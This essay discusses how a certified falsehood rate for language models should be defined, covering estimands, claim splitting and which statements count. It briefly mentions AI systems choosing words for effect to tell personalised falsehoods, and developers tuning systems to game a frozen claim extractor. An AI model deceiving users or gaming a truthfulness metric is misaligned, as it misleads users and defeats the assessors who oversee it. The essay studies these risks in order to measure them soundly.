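# What a certified falsehood rate for a language model should count

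## What a falsehood rate is and why its definition comes first

A falsehood rate is the number of falsehoods in a language model's output divided by the number of units checked. The unit may be a single claim, a whole response, a conversation or a user. A language model is a program that generates text, like the ones behind chatbots, and even the best models sometimes make false statements. Buyers, regulators and insurers would like to know how often this happens. An assessor could tell them by publishing a certificate, which states that a named system's falsehood rate is below a given limit, such as 1 percent.

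The 1 percent means nothing until the assessor has said what counts as a falsehood and what to divide by. Researchers already define the rate of hallucination, the usual word for things a model makes up, in different ways. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take in images as well as text, it is the share of responses that contain a hallucination. In *SEER* (2025), a test in which models copy out the passages of a text that show emotion, it is the share of copied passages that do not occur in the original, ignoring punctuation and capitals. The small model Phi4-mini-3.8B had a rate of 16.3 percent on one SEER task. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines the rate as the total probability that a trained model gives to hallucinated statements, which does not require anyone to read a response. All three rates are useful,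 but comparing 16.3 percent on one with 5 percent on another would not show which model makes up more.

### Estimand, estimator and estimate

"Estimand" is the statistical term for the exact quantity a measurement is meant to find. Statisticians want it defined before anyone collects data. The estimator is the procedure for estimating it, and the estimate is the resulting number.

Suppose a food inspector wants to know how often a bakery sells light loaves. The estimand might be the share of all loaves sold in March that weigh less than 800 grams at the moment of sale. For an estimator, the inspector buys 200 loaves at random times through the month, weighs each at the till, and divides the number of light ones by 200. If six are light, the estimate is 3 percent. A second inspector weighs the loaves as they leave the oven. Bread loses water as it cools, so this inspector finds fewer light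 loaves. Weighing ten thousand more would not close the gap, because the share of loaves that are light when hot is a different estimand. A third inspector asks what share of customers went home with at least one light loaf. That figure will usually be higher than 3 percent, since many people buy several loaves. All three inspectors can measure correctly, but any of them would be wrong to report the result as "the" rate of light loaves.

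Drug regulators faced the same problem and wrote rules for it. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings regulators and drug companies together to agree on technical standards. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019) defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that reflects the clinical question behind the trial. An estimator is a method of analysis for computing an estimate of the estimand from trial data, and the estimate is the resulting number. To define an estimand, trial planners specify the treatment and what they will compare it with, the patient population, the variable they will obtain for each patient, and a summary across the population, such as a difference in averages.

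They also have to say how they will handle events that intervene. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, for example, some patients may start a second medicine halfway through. One can ask how patients fare on the drug whatever else they take, or how they would have fared if no second medicine had been available. Both questions are legitimate, but they have different answers and require different data from the same people. ICH calls such occurrences intercurrent events and lists several strategies for them. Under one, stopping treatment because of side effects counts as a failure. Under another, the question covers only patients who could tolerate the drug. A chatbot's refusal to answer poses a similar choice. The assessor can count it as a failure or restrict the rate to questions the system would answer, and should say which.

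The analogy is limited because ICH's estimand is always an effect, a comparison between what would happen to the same patients under different treatments, whereas a falsehood rate describes one system and needs no comparison. But the order of work carries over. ICH wants planners to go from the question to the estimand and only then to the data and the analysis, so that they don't choose the question to suit convenient data. It expects some going back and forth, and asks planners to make sure that a reliable estimate is possible before they settle on an estimand. It discourages changing the estimand once the trial is under way, because this can damage the trial's credibility, and any such change should normally appear as a formal amendment.

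That last point seems, if anything, more pressing for a falsehood certificate, because a developer who can choose between several defensible denominators after seeing the results will often find one under which the system passes.

In *What Is Your Estimand?*, the social scientists Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask researchers to state their target without reference to any statistical model, then link it to a quantity that data could reveal under stated assumptions, and only then estimate. The second step is easy to skip. Chatbot users care about the share of claims reaching real people that are false, but an assessor can observe only the share of claims in a sample of conversations that certain reference works contradict. The two shares agree if the sample resembles real use and the reference works are right, and a certificate should say that it relies on both assumptions.

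### What the definition has to fix

A definition that two assessors could apply independently and agree on has seven parts. In the table, a claim is a single assertion about the world that can be judged true or false by itself, and a verdict is the label a claim receives after checking.

| Part | What the assessor must settle | Two choices that can give different rates |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which model version, with what instructions, tools and settings | Web search on; web search off |
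| Population of conversations | Whose questions, on what subjects, in what proportions | One month of all users' traffic; a fixed set of medical questions |
| Unit | What goes in the denominator | Claims; responses |
| Eligible statements | Which statements can count as falsehoods at all | Leave advice out; include it |
| Reference standard | Which sources and procedure decide the truth | A panel of experts; another language model |
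| Scoring rule | How a verdict turns into a number | A partly true claim is half an error; it is a whole one |
| Summary | How the numbers combine into one figure | The average over all subjects; the rate on the worst subject |

Recent work on AI evaluation has measured how much some of these choices matter, though mostly for test scores and task success rather than truth. On the choice of system and settings, *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared two small models on 2,365 multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no worked examples in the prompt, but trailed it by 16.6 points with two worked examples before every question. Averaging the two settings put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hid the reversal. The format of the examples was partly responsible, since Llama's drop disappeared when the researchers supplied the same two examples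 as earlier turns of a chat.

Li and Ni use this to decide when to average over a setting. If a reported result names the setting, as "two-shot accuracy" does, each value of that setting has its own estimand and number. If the result does not name the setting, and any value could stand in for any other, the evaluator averages over it. They decide this before the analysis and keep the settings apart when in doubt. A falsehood rate could average over different wordings of the same question, but there would be separate rates for web search on and web search off.

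A report on statistics for AI evaluation, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026 as AI 800-3, usefully distinguishes two populations of questions. As NIST's *New Report* explains, a single accuracy figure can describe how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, or how well it would do on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy and treats them as different estimands. Their point estimates may be similar, but their uncertainty differs, because the uncertainty in generalized accuracy includes the chance variation in which questions the test's makers picked. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Readers of a certificate will nearly always take it in the wider sense, as a promise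 about the questions they will ask.

The choice of reference standard can change which system ranks first. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reanalysed public records of tests on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. On one benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts labelled the results, but GPT-4o ranked first when the labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a model from the same developer. On another benchmark, counting a task as a success if any of four attempts worked, instead of scoring a single attempt, raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. Counting a falsehood if any of four attempts contained one would make a system look worse, because it would have four chances to say something untrue.

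Huang's results also suggest that definitions are not the only problem. Among the 45 pairings of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, changing the weight given to each code repository altered the conclusion for only one pair. In 39 pairs, the gap was too small or too uncertain to tell which entry was better. A careful definition does not make up for a small sample, but it does make it possible to say what the sample is too small to show.

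### The proposal to certify truthfulness

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues gave the fullest account of certifying truthfulness in *Truthful AI* (2021), before chatbots were widespread. They worried that AI systems would come to choose their words for effect, for instance to make a sale, and that one system could then tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people. They proposed standards of truthfulness for AI and institutions to check whether systems meet them.

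Evans and colleagues chose narrow truthfulness as their standard, which requires only that a system avoid stating falsehoods. It doesn't matter why the system made a statement or how any particular listener took it, and the system almost never has to disclose anything, since it may always stay silent. Broad truthfulness also requires not misleading people with true statements, being clear and informative, and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. Evans and colleagues want these too, but think they are too vague to base a fair rule on. Because nobody knows the truth of everything, they soften even the narrow standard in practice to avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

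A truthful system states something only if it is true, whereas an honest system states something only if it believes it. An undeluded system believes something only if it is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still state falsehoods.

Evans and colleagues give several reasons not to certify honesty instead, even though a sincere mistake seems more forgivable than a lie. It is unclear what it means for a language model to believe something, and a developer could evade an honesty standard by building a system that nobody can interpret. A large product may consist of many models with no clear boundary between them, and it could mislead users through a model that believes what it says, as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who believes the script. And if training rewards both honesty and some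 useful falsehood, the easiest way for a system to satisfy both is to come to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues think a test of honesty could still supplement a truthfulness standard, and that seems right. But a falsehood rate doesn't require one, because an assessor can count falsehoods by checking the text against the facts, without a theory of machine belief.

Systems would be checked both before and after deployment. In certification, which comes before, an evaluator tests the system as a whole and certifies it only if it meets the standard. In adjudication, which comes after, someone reports a statement and a body decides whether that statement, or the system, fell short. Evans and colleagues describe two difficulties with certification. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in 1,000, the test needs at least thousands of inputs. (At exactly that rate, a random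 sample of 3,000 inputs would still contain no negligent falsehoods about 5 percent of the time.) The test inputs must also resemble real use, because testers who behave differently from customers could certify a system that is truthful only with them. Adjudication can partly make up for this because it draws on real conversations. For the same reason, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators might search the first few hundred conversations after launch, where users consent.

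They list four possible measures in a single sentence of a long paper: the average number of negligent falsehoods per claim, per word, per question answered or per conversation. They leave the choice open, though the four would give very different numbers for the same transcripts. In a footnote, they warn that the wrong choice invites manipulation, for instance by padding an answer with obviously true claims, and suggest combining several measures. They also propose searching for the worst falsehoods a system can be brought to state, which no average would reveal.

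Five years later, nobody seems to have issued a certificate of this kind. The closest equivalent is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists hallucination testing under the standard's reliability heading. According to an April 2026 copy of the requirement, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a company must appoint outside experts to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months and keep a report of the method, findings and repairs. The requirement sets no maximum rate and specifies no denominator. The process also includes a separate audit of the company's governance, policies and operational controls, which BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes. All this may well make an agent more reliable, but two certified companies could still have very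 different falsehood rates or count falsehoods in incompatible ways.

In its 2026 *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators, AIUC argued that an assessment should cover the whole configured system, including the model version, prompts, retrieval sources, memory and tools. In its view, testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. It also wants anything affected by a material change to be reassessed. A falsehood certificate that followed this approach would name the configuration tested, and the system would need at least a partial retest if the developer changed the prompt or the search tool.

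### An answer to score

The choices are easier to judge with a concrete case. Suppose a person who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has a headache and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take and where the drug came from. The invented answer below has ten statements, each followed by a note that gives the facts.

1. "Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug." True.
2. "Boots developed it in Britain in the 1960s." True.
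3. "It first went on sale in Britain in 1974." False. British sales began in 1969, and 1974 is the year of the American launch.
4. "It does not affect blood pressure." False, and dangerous for this user.
5. "I think, but am not sure, that the US first approved lisinopril in 1992." False, with a hedge. The approval came in 1987.
6. "Ibuprofen's discoverer told nobody for a week." Unverifiable. It may be so, but no known record settles it.
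7. "Paracetamol is the more sensible choice." Advice.
8. "Millions of people take ibuprofen without trouble." True, but misleading as an answer to someone on lisinopril.
9. "Stewart Adams discovered ibuprofen working alone." Partly true. Adams, a pharmacologist at Boots, did discover it, but with colleagues, among them the chemist John Nicholson.
10. "Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor." True.

Assessing statement 4 requires some pharmacology. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, which lowers blood pressure by blocking an enzyme that helps produce angiotensin II, a hormone that narrows the blood vessels. Ibuprofen suppresses prostaglandins, substances that help the kidneys maintain their blood supply and remove salt. It can therefore raise blood pressure and weaken lisinopril's effect, and the two drugs together can injure the kidneys, especially in people who are elderly, dehydrated or taking a diuretic.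 One tablet for one headache will not harm most people, but someone who believes statement 4 has no reason to stop at one, and statement 8 will reassure them further.

An assessor has to decide how to count even the harmless statement 2. It names a company, a country and a decade, so it could count as one claim or three in the denominator.

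## Splitting an answer into claims

Counting statement 2 as three claims would make the same answer look more accurate. Suppose an assessor counts all ten statements and treats only statements 3 and 4 as false, which gives a falsehood rate of 20 percent. If statement 2 is split into three claims, the denominator rises to twelve and the rate falls to 16.7 percent. A certificate should therefore include the splitting rule in its definition of the rate, because otherwise whoever writes the splitting software chooses the denominator.

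The effect can be much larger within one sentence. An example is "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics." She did win two Nobel Prizes, but the second was in chemistry.

| Claims the assessor lists | False claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Born in Warsaw; born in 1867; won a Nobel Prize in physics; won two Nobel Prizes in physics | 1 of 4 | 25% |
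| The same four, plus: won two Nobel Prizes | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Born in Warsaw; born in 1867; won two Nobel Prizes; won a Nobel Prize in physics | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The last split loses the error because no claim connects the number of prizes with the field. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) found a similar mistake in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. Their checking model accepted "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical" as covering the point that music can release dopamine, even though the two claims don't imply it.

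Splitting answers into finer claims usually lowers the falsehood rate over a whole test. If 4 percent of sentences contain exactly one false detail, and each sentence yields one claim, then 4 percent of claims are false. At five claims per sentence, the rate is 0.8 percent, and a system that failed a 1 percent limit now passes. The rate falls less when errors cluster. If a model describes the life of the wrong person, nearly every detail is false, so splitting adds false claims as well as true ones.

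### Extraction, rewriting and duplicates

Most methods cut a response into sentences and give each one to a language model, which lists the claims in it. The instructions have to specify when to stop splitting. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires a claim to be indivisible, meaning it cannot be split into simpler claims without losing some of its meaning. This rule is hard to apply. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits naturally into one claim per state, but could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They conclude that the process has no clear endpoint and do not evaluate how finely claims are split.

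One possible stopping rule is to drop any claim that another claim on the list implies. "Won two Nobel Prizes in physics" implies "won two Nobel Prizes" and "won a Nobel Prize in physics". Removing those two from the five-claim list leaves three claims, one of them false, for a falsehood rate of 33 percent. This rule keeps weaker versions of a claim out of the denominator, but it doesn't determine whether "born in Warsaw in 1867" is one claim or two.

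Each claim must then make sense alone, since the checker may see nothing else. Statement 4 of the ibuprofen answer, for instance, becomes "Ibuprofen does not affect blood pressure." Replacing pronouns is easier than restoring missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well by itself, but a checker might find Smith opposing the regulation of health care and mark the claim false.

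To test how often this matters, the researchers had a model add as much context as it could to each claim, then searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5 to 13.5 percent of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. Some of that may be noise from the searches, but it is large compared with a limit of 1 percent.

Rewriting can also introduce claims that the system never made. One answer in the study listed several medical advances and, under digital health, said that "these technologies" could make health care more affordable. The splitter's rewritten claim also credited brain mapping, immunotherapy and the rest of the list with this, so it could be false because of the splitter's change rather than anything the system said.

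The last step is to remove duplicates. Metropolitansky and Larson deleted duplicate claims that a method had listed for the same sentence, which reduced their total only from 73,681 to 73,229. Exact matching misses near-copies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) shows one method counting "was a community leader" twice because one copy had "an" instead of "a".

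An assessor also has to decide whether to merge repeated claims across a whole response. A model could inflate its accuracy by repeating one correct fact, as Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) point out in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, a test of answers about British government services. Merging repeats prevents this, but it also means that a dangerous falsehood stated three times counts only once. That seems acceptable in a rate per claim, as long as the rule treats true and false repeats alike.

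### How the methods developed

Min, Krishna and colleagues set the pattern with *FActScore* (2023), which scores a response y as

f(y) = S / T,

where T is the number of "atomic facts" in the response and S is the number that a chosen knowledge source supports. The model's score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so refusals drop out. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, an atomic fact is a short statement containing a single piece of information, and every one has equal weight. FActScore was designed for biographies and treats everything it extracts as checkable, opinions included.

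SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the approach to other subjects. It keeps FActScore's small units but adds a step that replaces vague references and another that drops claims irrelevant to the question. The relevance step can drop false claims before they are checked. Statement 5 of the ibuprofen answer, about when the US approved lisinopril, answers neither of the user's questions, so SAFE might never check it.

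Song, Kim and Iyyer objected that this step discards many checkable claims. Their VeriScore, from the same year, counts only verifiable claims, whether or not they are relevant. A single prompt selects, splits and rewrites the claims in a sentence, using the three sentences before it and the one after it as context.

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, has three stages. In the first, a model keeps verifiable content and cuts the rest. For example, if a sentence says an explosion spun a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, the model keeps the number and drops "mind blowing". In the second stage, the model looks for ambiguity and judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. The third stage splits what remains into stand-alone claims and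 usually puts inferred context in square brackets, so a checker can see what was added.

Dropping ambiguous sentences makes sense for a fact-checker who wants to avoid unfair verdicts. It is riskier in a certificate, because a system that writes vaguely would have fewer of its statements checked.

Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o to run four methods on the same 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. One was DnD, another method from 2024, which splits and rewrites in one prompt. As an illustration, the last column below shows the falsehood rate each method would give if all four had found the same 300 false claims.

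| Method | Claims extracted | Sentences with at least one claim | Claims that follow from the text | Rate with 300 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 40.4% | 99.2% | 4.0% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 58.3% | 99.0% | 2.4% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 98.7% | 96.6% | 1.2% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 96.5% | 89.1% | 1.0% |

In practice the number of false claims would change too. Metropolitansky and Larson also describe SAFE as only splitting and rewriting, which leaves out a relevance check that would have lowered its total. Even so, a nearly fourfold difference in the denominator is hard to ignore. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63 percent of the sentences used for comparison. SAFE and DnD extracted claims from nearly all the sentences, whereas VeriScore extracted none from about a third of the sentences in which the annotators had found a claim. Claimify agreed most closely with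 the annotators, though its developers designed the evaluation and ran it on a single dataset.

Trained verifiers have since begun to replace these chains of prompts. VeriFastScore, from 2025, uses one trained model to extract and check claims together. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also train the model to decide when to search. It copies claims from the response and groups them by the person or thing they concern. It checks the groups it is confident about without searching, and runs one search for each of the others. Zheng and colleagues have no separate rule for what counts as one claim. The model learns this from the claim lists in VeriFastScore's training data, including what to leave out. Its prompt also gives the approximate number of claims in the response, so someone has to estimate the denominator of the falsehood rate before the model extracts any claims.

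Zheng and colleagues compared extracted claims with human annotators' lists in FaStFact-Bench. They scored each method by F1, which is 100 for a perfect match and falls when a method misses listed claims or adds unlisted ones. EAVer scored 74.2, SAFE 56.8, VeriScore 46.6 and FActScore 31.0. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the older methods extract too many fine or redundant claims. The model underlying EAVer already scored 71.8 before this training, so the training added only 2.4 points. The older methods are still in use. Majithia and colleagues adapted SAFE's splitter for their benchmark, and Amatya and colleagues scored long answers with VeriScore.

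### How much the results move

The most direct test of granularity is *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024), which split biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models in seven ways. The number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1 to 35.3 percent.

The finest and coarsest methods both gave an average of 33.0 percent. The score of 24.1 came from a method that splits sentences by their grammar and produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 86 percent of its claims followed from the original sentences. Badly extracted claims changed the average more than small claims did. These models made so many errors that finer splitting probably multiplied false and true claims at about the same rate, so the result might not hold for a system near a 1 percent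 limit.

The grammatical method also reversed the ranking of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored higher under the other six methods, but under this one it scored 35.6 percent and ChatGPT scored 36.8 percent.

Results can also vary when the method stays the same. Amatya and colleagues found that two scoring runs gave identical claim lists for fewer than half of the responses. The wording of the instructions seems to matter less than the worked examples. Two of Wanner and colleagues' prompts, with different instructions but the same worked examples, produced 32.9 and 32.6 claims per biography. A prompt with more finely split examples produced 43.5.

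Splitting claims more finely does not reliably improve the checking. In *MiniCheck* (2024), researchers broke each claim into two to four smaller ones and accepted the original only if the source document supported every part. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, and the results for specialised checkers were mixed. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight fall in performance under the same rule, possibly because some parts were inessential and hard to verify. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the benefit depends on the checker.

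### Fixing the unit in a certificate

An assessor could freeze one extractor and identify it in the certificate. The certificate would need to give the model version, prompt, worked examples and settings as well as the method's name, because a method such as VeriScore can run on different language models. The assessor should also publish the extracted claims, since even a frozen extractor may not produce the same list twice.

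A frozen extractor keeps its errors, and the company hosting the underlying model may withdraw it. Replacing the model may do little harm. Wanner and colleagues used a cheaper model than the original FActScore study, and their scores and claim counts both correlated above 0.97 with the published ones. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a constant shift, so the assessor would still need to run some old responses through the new extractor. The bigger problem with freezing the extractor is that developers can train their systems to suit one they know, for instance by packing easy true details into sentences that it splits finely.

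Claim lists made by people avoid dependence on any one model, but they are slow to produce, and people disagree too. Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators only had to mark whether each sentence contained a factual claim, which is easier than splitting it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one. People may also split less finely, since Majithia and colleagues' automatic splitter generally listed two or three more items than their annotators did.

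Majithia and colleagues split their reference answers into claims once, in advance, and keep those lists fixed. An assessor cannot do this for the tested system's answers, which don't exist until the test begins. Human-written lists of the claims in those answers are probably most useful for checking the extractor on a sample of a few hundred responses.

Counting sentences is the cheapest option because it avoids the extra checking that splitting requires, which *MiniCheck* puts at two to four times the cost. Assessors will also nearly always agree on the number of sentences, although they need a rule for bullet points. But the Curie sentence would count as wholly false, and a developer could lower the rate by having the system write its true statements in shorter sentences. Checkers may also be too lenient with long sentences. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*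 (2026) found that statements with several parts sometimes passed on evidence for only some of them.

For most certificates, it seems best to use a frozen extractor and to report the rate per sentence and the average number of claims per sentence beside the main figure. If a new version of a system improves per claim but not per sentence, the assessor should check whether it is only putting more claims into each sentence.

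## Deciding which statements can count as false

Statement 7 of the ibuprofen answer, "Paracetamol is the more sensible choice", is advice. If advice cannot be false, the statement should not count toward the total, and the falsehood rate rises from two in ten to two in nine, or 22.2 percent. Extraction tools often make this decision without reporting it, by dropping text they classify as unverifiable. A certificate should instead give a procedure that other assessors can repeat, such as the one below, which they apply from top to bottom.

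| Test | Example | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Does it assert anything? | "Shall I go on?" | Leaves it out if not |
| Does it belong to a story or role that the user asked for? | "The dragon landed in Leeds." | Leaves it out |
| Is it a value judgement or advice? | "Paracetamol is the more sensible choice." | Leaves out the judgement but keeps any specific fact it implies |
| Is it a prediction or a conditional? | "The trial will end in May." | Keeps it if evidence available by the scoring date can settle it |
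| Is it about the system itself? | "I checked the file." | Checks it against logs and settings |
| Could the reference standard settle it? | "Ibuprofen's discoverer told nobody for a week." | Marks it undecided if not |

Leaving a statement out removes it from both the numerator and the denominator of the falsehood rate. The certificate needs a separate rule for undecided claims, because they are about the world and may well be false.

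Greetings, questions, offers and sentences that break off too early assert nothing. Claims with vague words are harder to classify. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three annotators label 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Their guidelines exclude the claim that Japan's government has a "large" budget for foreign students' scholarships, since readers may disagree about what is large. The claim becomes eligible if it gives a figure of 22.2 billion yen.

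Excluding every statement that contains a relative term would go too far, however. *Fact-opinion differentiation*, an analysis of a survey of Americans, treats the statement that ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017 as factual. "Significant" has no fixed threshold, but ISIS had lost 95 percent of its territory by the end of that year. An assessor could keep a vague claim if every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict. Statement 8, that millions of people take ibuprofen without trouble, is eligible under this rule.

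Fiction needs a similar distinction, between claims about a story and sentences within it. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) classes as verifiable the claim that Achilles kills Hector in Book XXII of the *Iliad*, because anyone can look it up. A sentence within a requested story is not a claim about the real world. Role-play falls between these cases. If a user asks a chatbot to write a doctor's lines for a play, any medical mistakes in them are part of the fiction. But if the user tells the chatbot to act as a doctor and then describes a real headache, its answers should count as claims, because a reasonable user would take them as real medical information.

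### Opinions and advice that imply facts

American courts have had to decide in defamation cases when an opinion can be false. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) arose from a brawl at a high-school wrestling match in Ohio. The coach, Michael Milkovich, testified about the brawl at an official hearing and again in court. A newspaper columnist then wrote that everyone at the match knew Milkovich had lied under oath, and Milkovich sued. The Ohio courts eventually ruled that the column was protected opinion, partly because readers expect exaggeration on the sports page.

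The Supreme Court reversed this. It held that opinions have no separate exemption, because someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies knowledge of facts that show Jones lied. The test is whether a statement implies a fact that someone could prove false. The column implied such a fact, since a court could check it by comparing Milkovich's testimony at the hearing with his later testimony. By contrast, the Court said, the opinion that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin implies nothing that could be proved false. The Court also protected exaggeration and parody that nobody could reasonably take as fact.

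A certificate doesn't have to follow defamation law, which exists to protect reputations. But the rule about implied facts would keep developers from evading the count by training a system to begin its claims with "In my view". The Court also observed that "I think Jones lied" can be false either because the speaker doesn't think Jones lied or because Jones didn't lie. Only the second kind of falsehood matters for a falsehood rate, as is ordinarily the case in a defamation suit.

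In statement 7, "sensible" is a judgement that weighs pain relief against risk. But a reader who takes lisinopril would also infer the factual claim that paracetamol is less likely than ibuprofen to interfere with their treatment. Standard medical advice supports this, so statement 7 contributes a true claim. If the chatbot had recommended naproxen instead, the implied claim would be false, because naproxen is in the same class of drugs as ibuprofen and interacts with lisinopril in the same way. An assessor who excluded all advice would miss that error, even though users may be more likely to act on a recommendation than on anything else in the answer.

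This rule needs limits, because any recommendation has countless premises, and listing them all would fill the denominator with trivial truths. The assessor should include only the most specific claim that a reasonable reader would infer, whether it is true or false, since adding only false claims would push the rate up.

Leaving out interpretive judgements can easily exclude checkable claims too. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a memo that calls its "source-grounded investment view" of the retailer Home Depot "constructive". The researchers leave this sentence out of the error rate as an interpretive judgement. "Constructive" is a judgement, but "source-grounded" implies that the memo's sources support the view, which someone could check by reading them.

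### Moral statements

Some value judgements, such as "Breaking a promise is wrong", have no factual premise to check, and philosophers disagree about whether such statements can be true. Moral realists think that some moral statements are true whatever anyone believes about them. A. J. Ayer argued in the 1930s that moral statements only express feelings, like a cheer or a boo, and so are neither true nor false. J. L. Mackie argued in the 1970s that they are claims about objective values, but that no such values exist, so every statement that something is right or wrong is false.

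An assessor who followed Mackie would count all these moral statements as false, while one who followed Ayer would count none. A realist would need a list of moral truths to check them against. The assessor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because none of these positions provides a test that two assessors with different values could apply and agree on. That seems reason enough to leave moral statements out. A system could then defend slavery and still receive the certificate, so a buyer who worries about this needs another kind of test.

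### How reliably people and models sort claims

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, doubted that journalists who fact-check politicians can separate fact from opinion as cleanly as they suppose. They objected that fact-checkers rate a statement containing several facts as if it contained one, and call predictions accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. They argued that these practices assume facts are unambiguous and not open to political debate.

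Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn on outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also presented a study that found fact-checking to be highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. He added that Amazeen had ignored how verifiable facts differ from claims about the future, and that she had ignored disputes about what causes social and economic events.

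Later evidence supports Amazeen on consistency. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared the American outlets Snopes and PolitiFact and, after adjustment, found one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims. The two outlets could still share a bias. They also choose what to check, so both had already judged all 749 claims checkable. The assessor of a chatbot, however, has to sort every statement in the sample, including those that are hard to classify.

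Ordinary readers are bad at telling statements of fact from opinions. In the 2019 survey behind *Fact-opinion differentiation*, respondents labelled 12 statements as one or the other, and 45.7 percent did no better than chance. Only 26 percent recognised "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a statement of fact, though it is false. The researchers suspect that many of the others thought people who believe this are wrong but entitled to their opinion. Annotators who reasoned this way would label some falsehoods as opinions and so leave them out of a certificate's count.

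Annotators with relevant degrees also disagree. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, asked two such annotators in each of five fields which of 958 claims were scientifically worth checking. They agreed on 77 percent of the claims, but their chance-corrected agreement score was only 0.29. The score was 0.43 for physical sciences and mathematics and 0.17 for arts and humanities. Being scientifically worth checking is a narrower criterion than being possibly false, so an assessor's annotators might agree more often.

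Language models seem to distinguish checkable conditions from those requiring judgement well only in easy cases. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models whether a fixed check could settle each of 832 conditions or whether it required judgement. A fixed check can settle whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but whether a disclosure is "adequate" requires judgement. Agreement scores between pairs of models were 0.92 to 0.99 on clear examples, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance. GPT-4o called 41 of those 231 conditions checkable, while Llama-3.1-70B called 145 checkable. Detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more but didn't make them more accurate. These were mostly older models, and they were sorting rules rather than claims in answers. Even so, an assessor shouldn't treat agreement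 between several models as proof that they have sorted the claims correctly.

Software that detects subjective language is a poor way to decide which statements can count as false. The English version of the detector in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) has an F1 score of only 0.78 out of 1, and a sentence with an objective tone may still not be checkable. In data from CheckThat! 2025, a competition for such detectors, "The trend is expected to reverse as soon as next month" is labeled objective (*DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, 2025). The competition's guidelines also count reports of other people's opinions as objective (quoted in *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025*, 2025). That rule suits a certificate, because whether a critic called a film dull is a matter of fact.

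Given this disagreement, it seems safest to keep doubtful statements in. Niwa and colleagues excluded a claim only if all three annotators judged it impossible to evaluate. An opinion kept by mistake will probably end up among the undecided claims, where readers of the certificate can see it, but they can't see a factual claim that the assessor dropped by mistake.

### Predictions and conditionals

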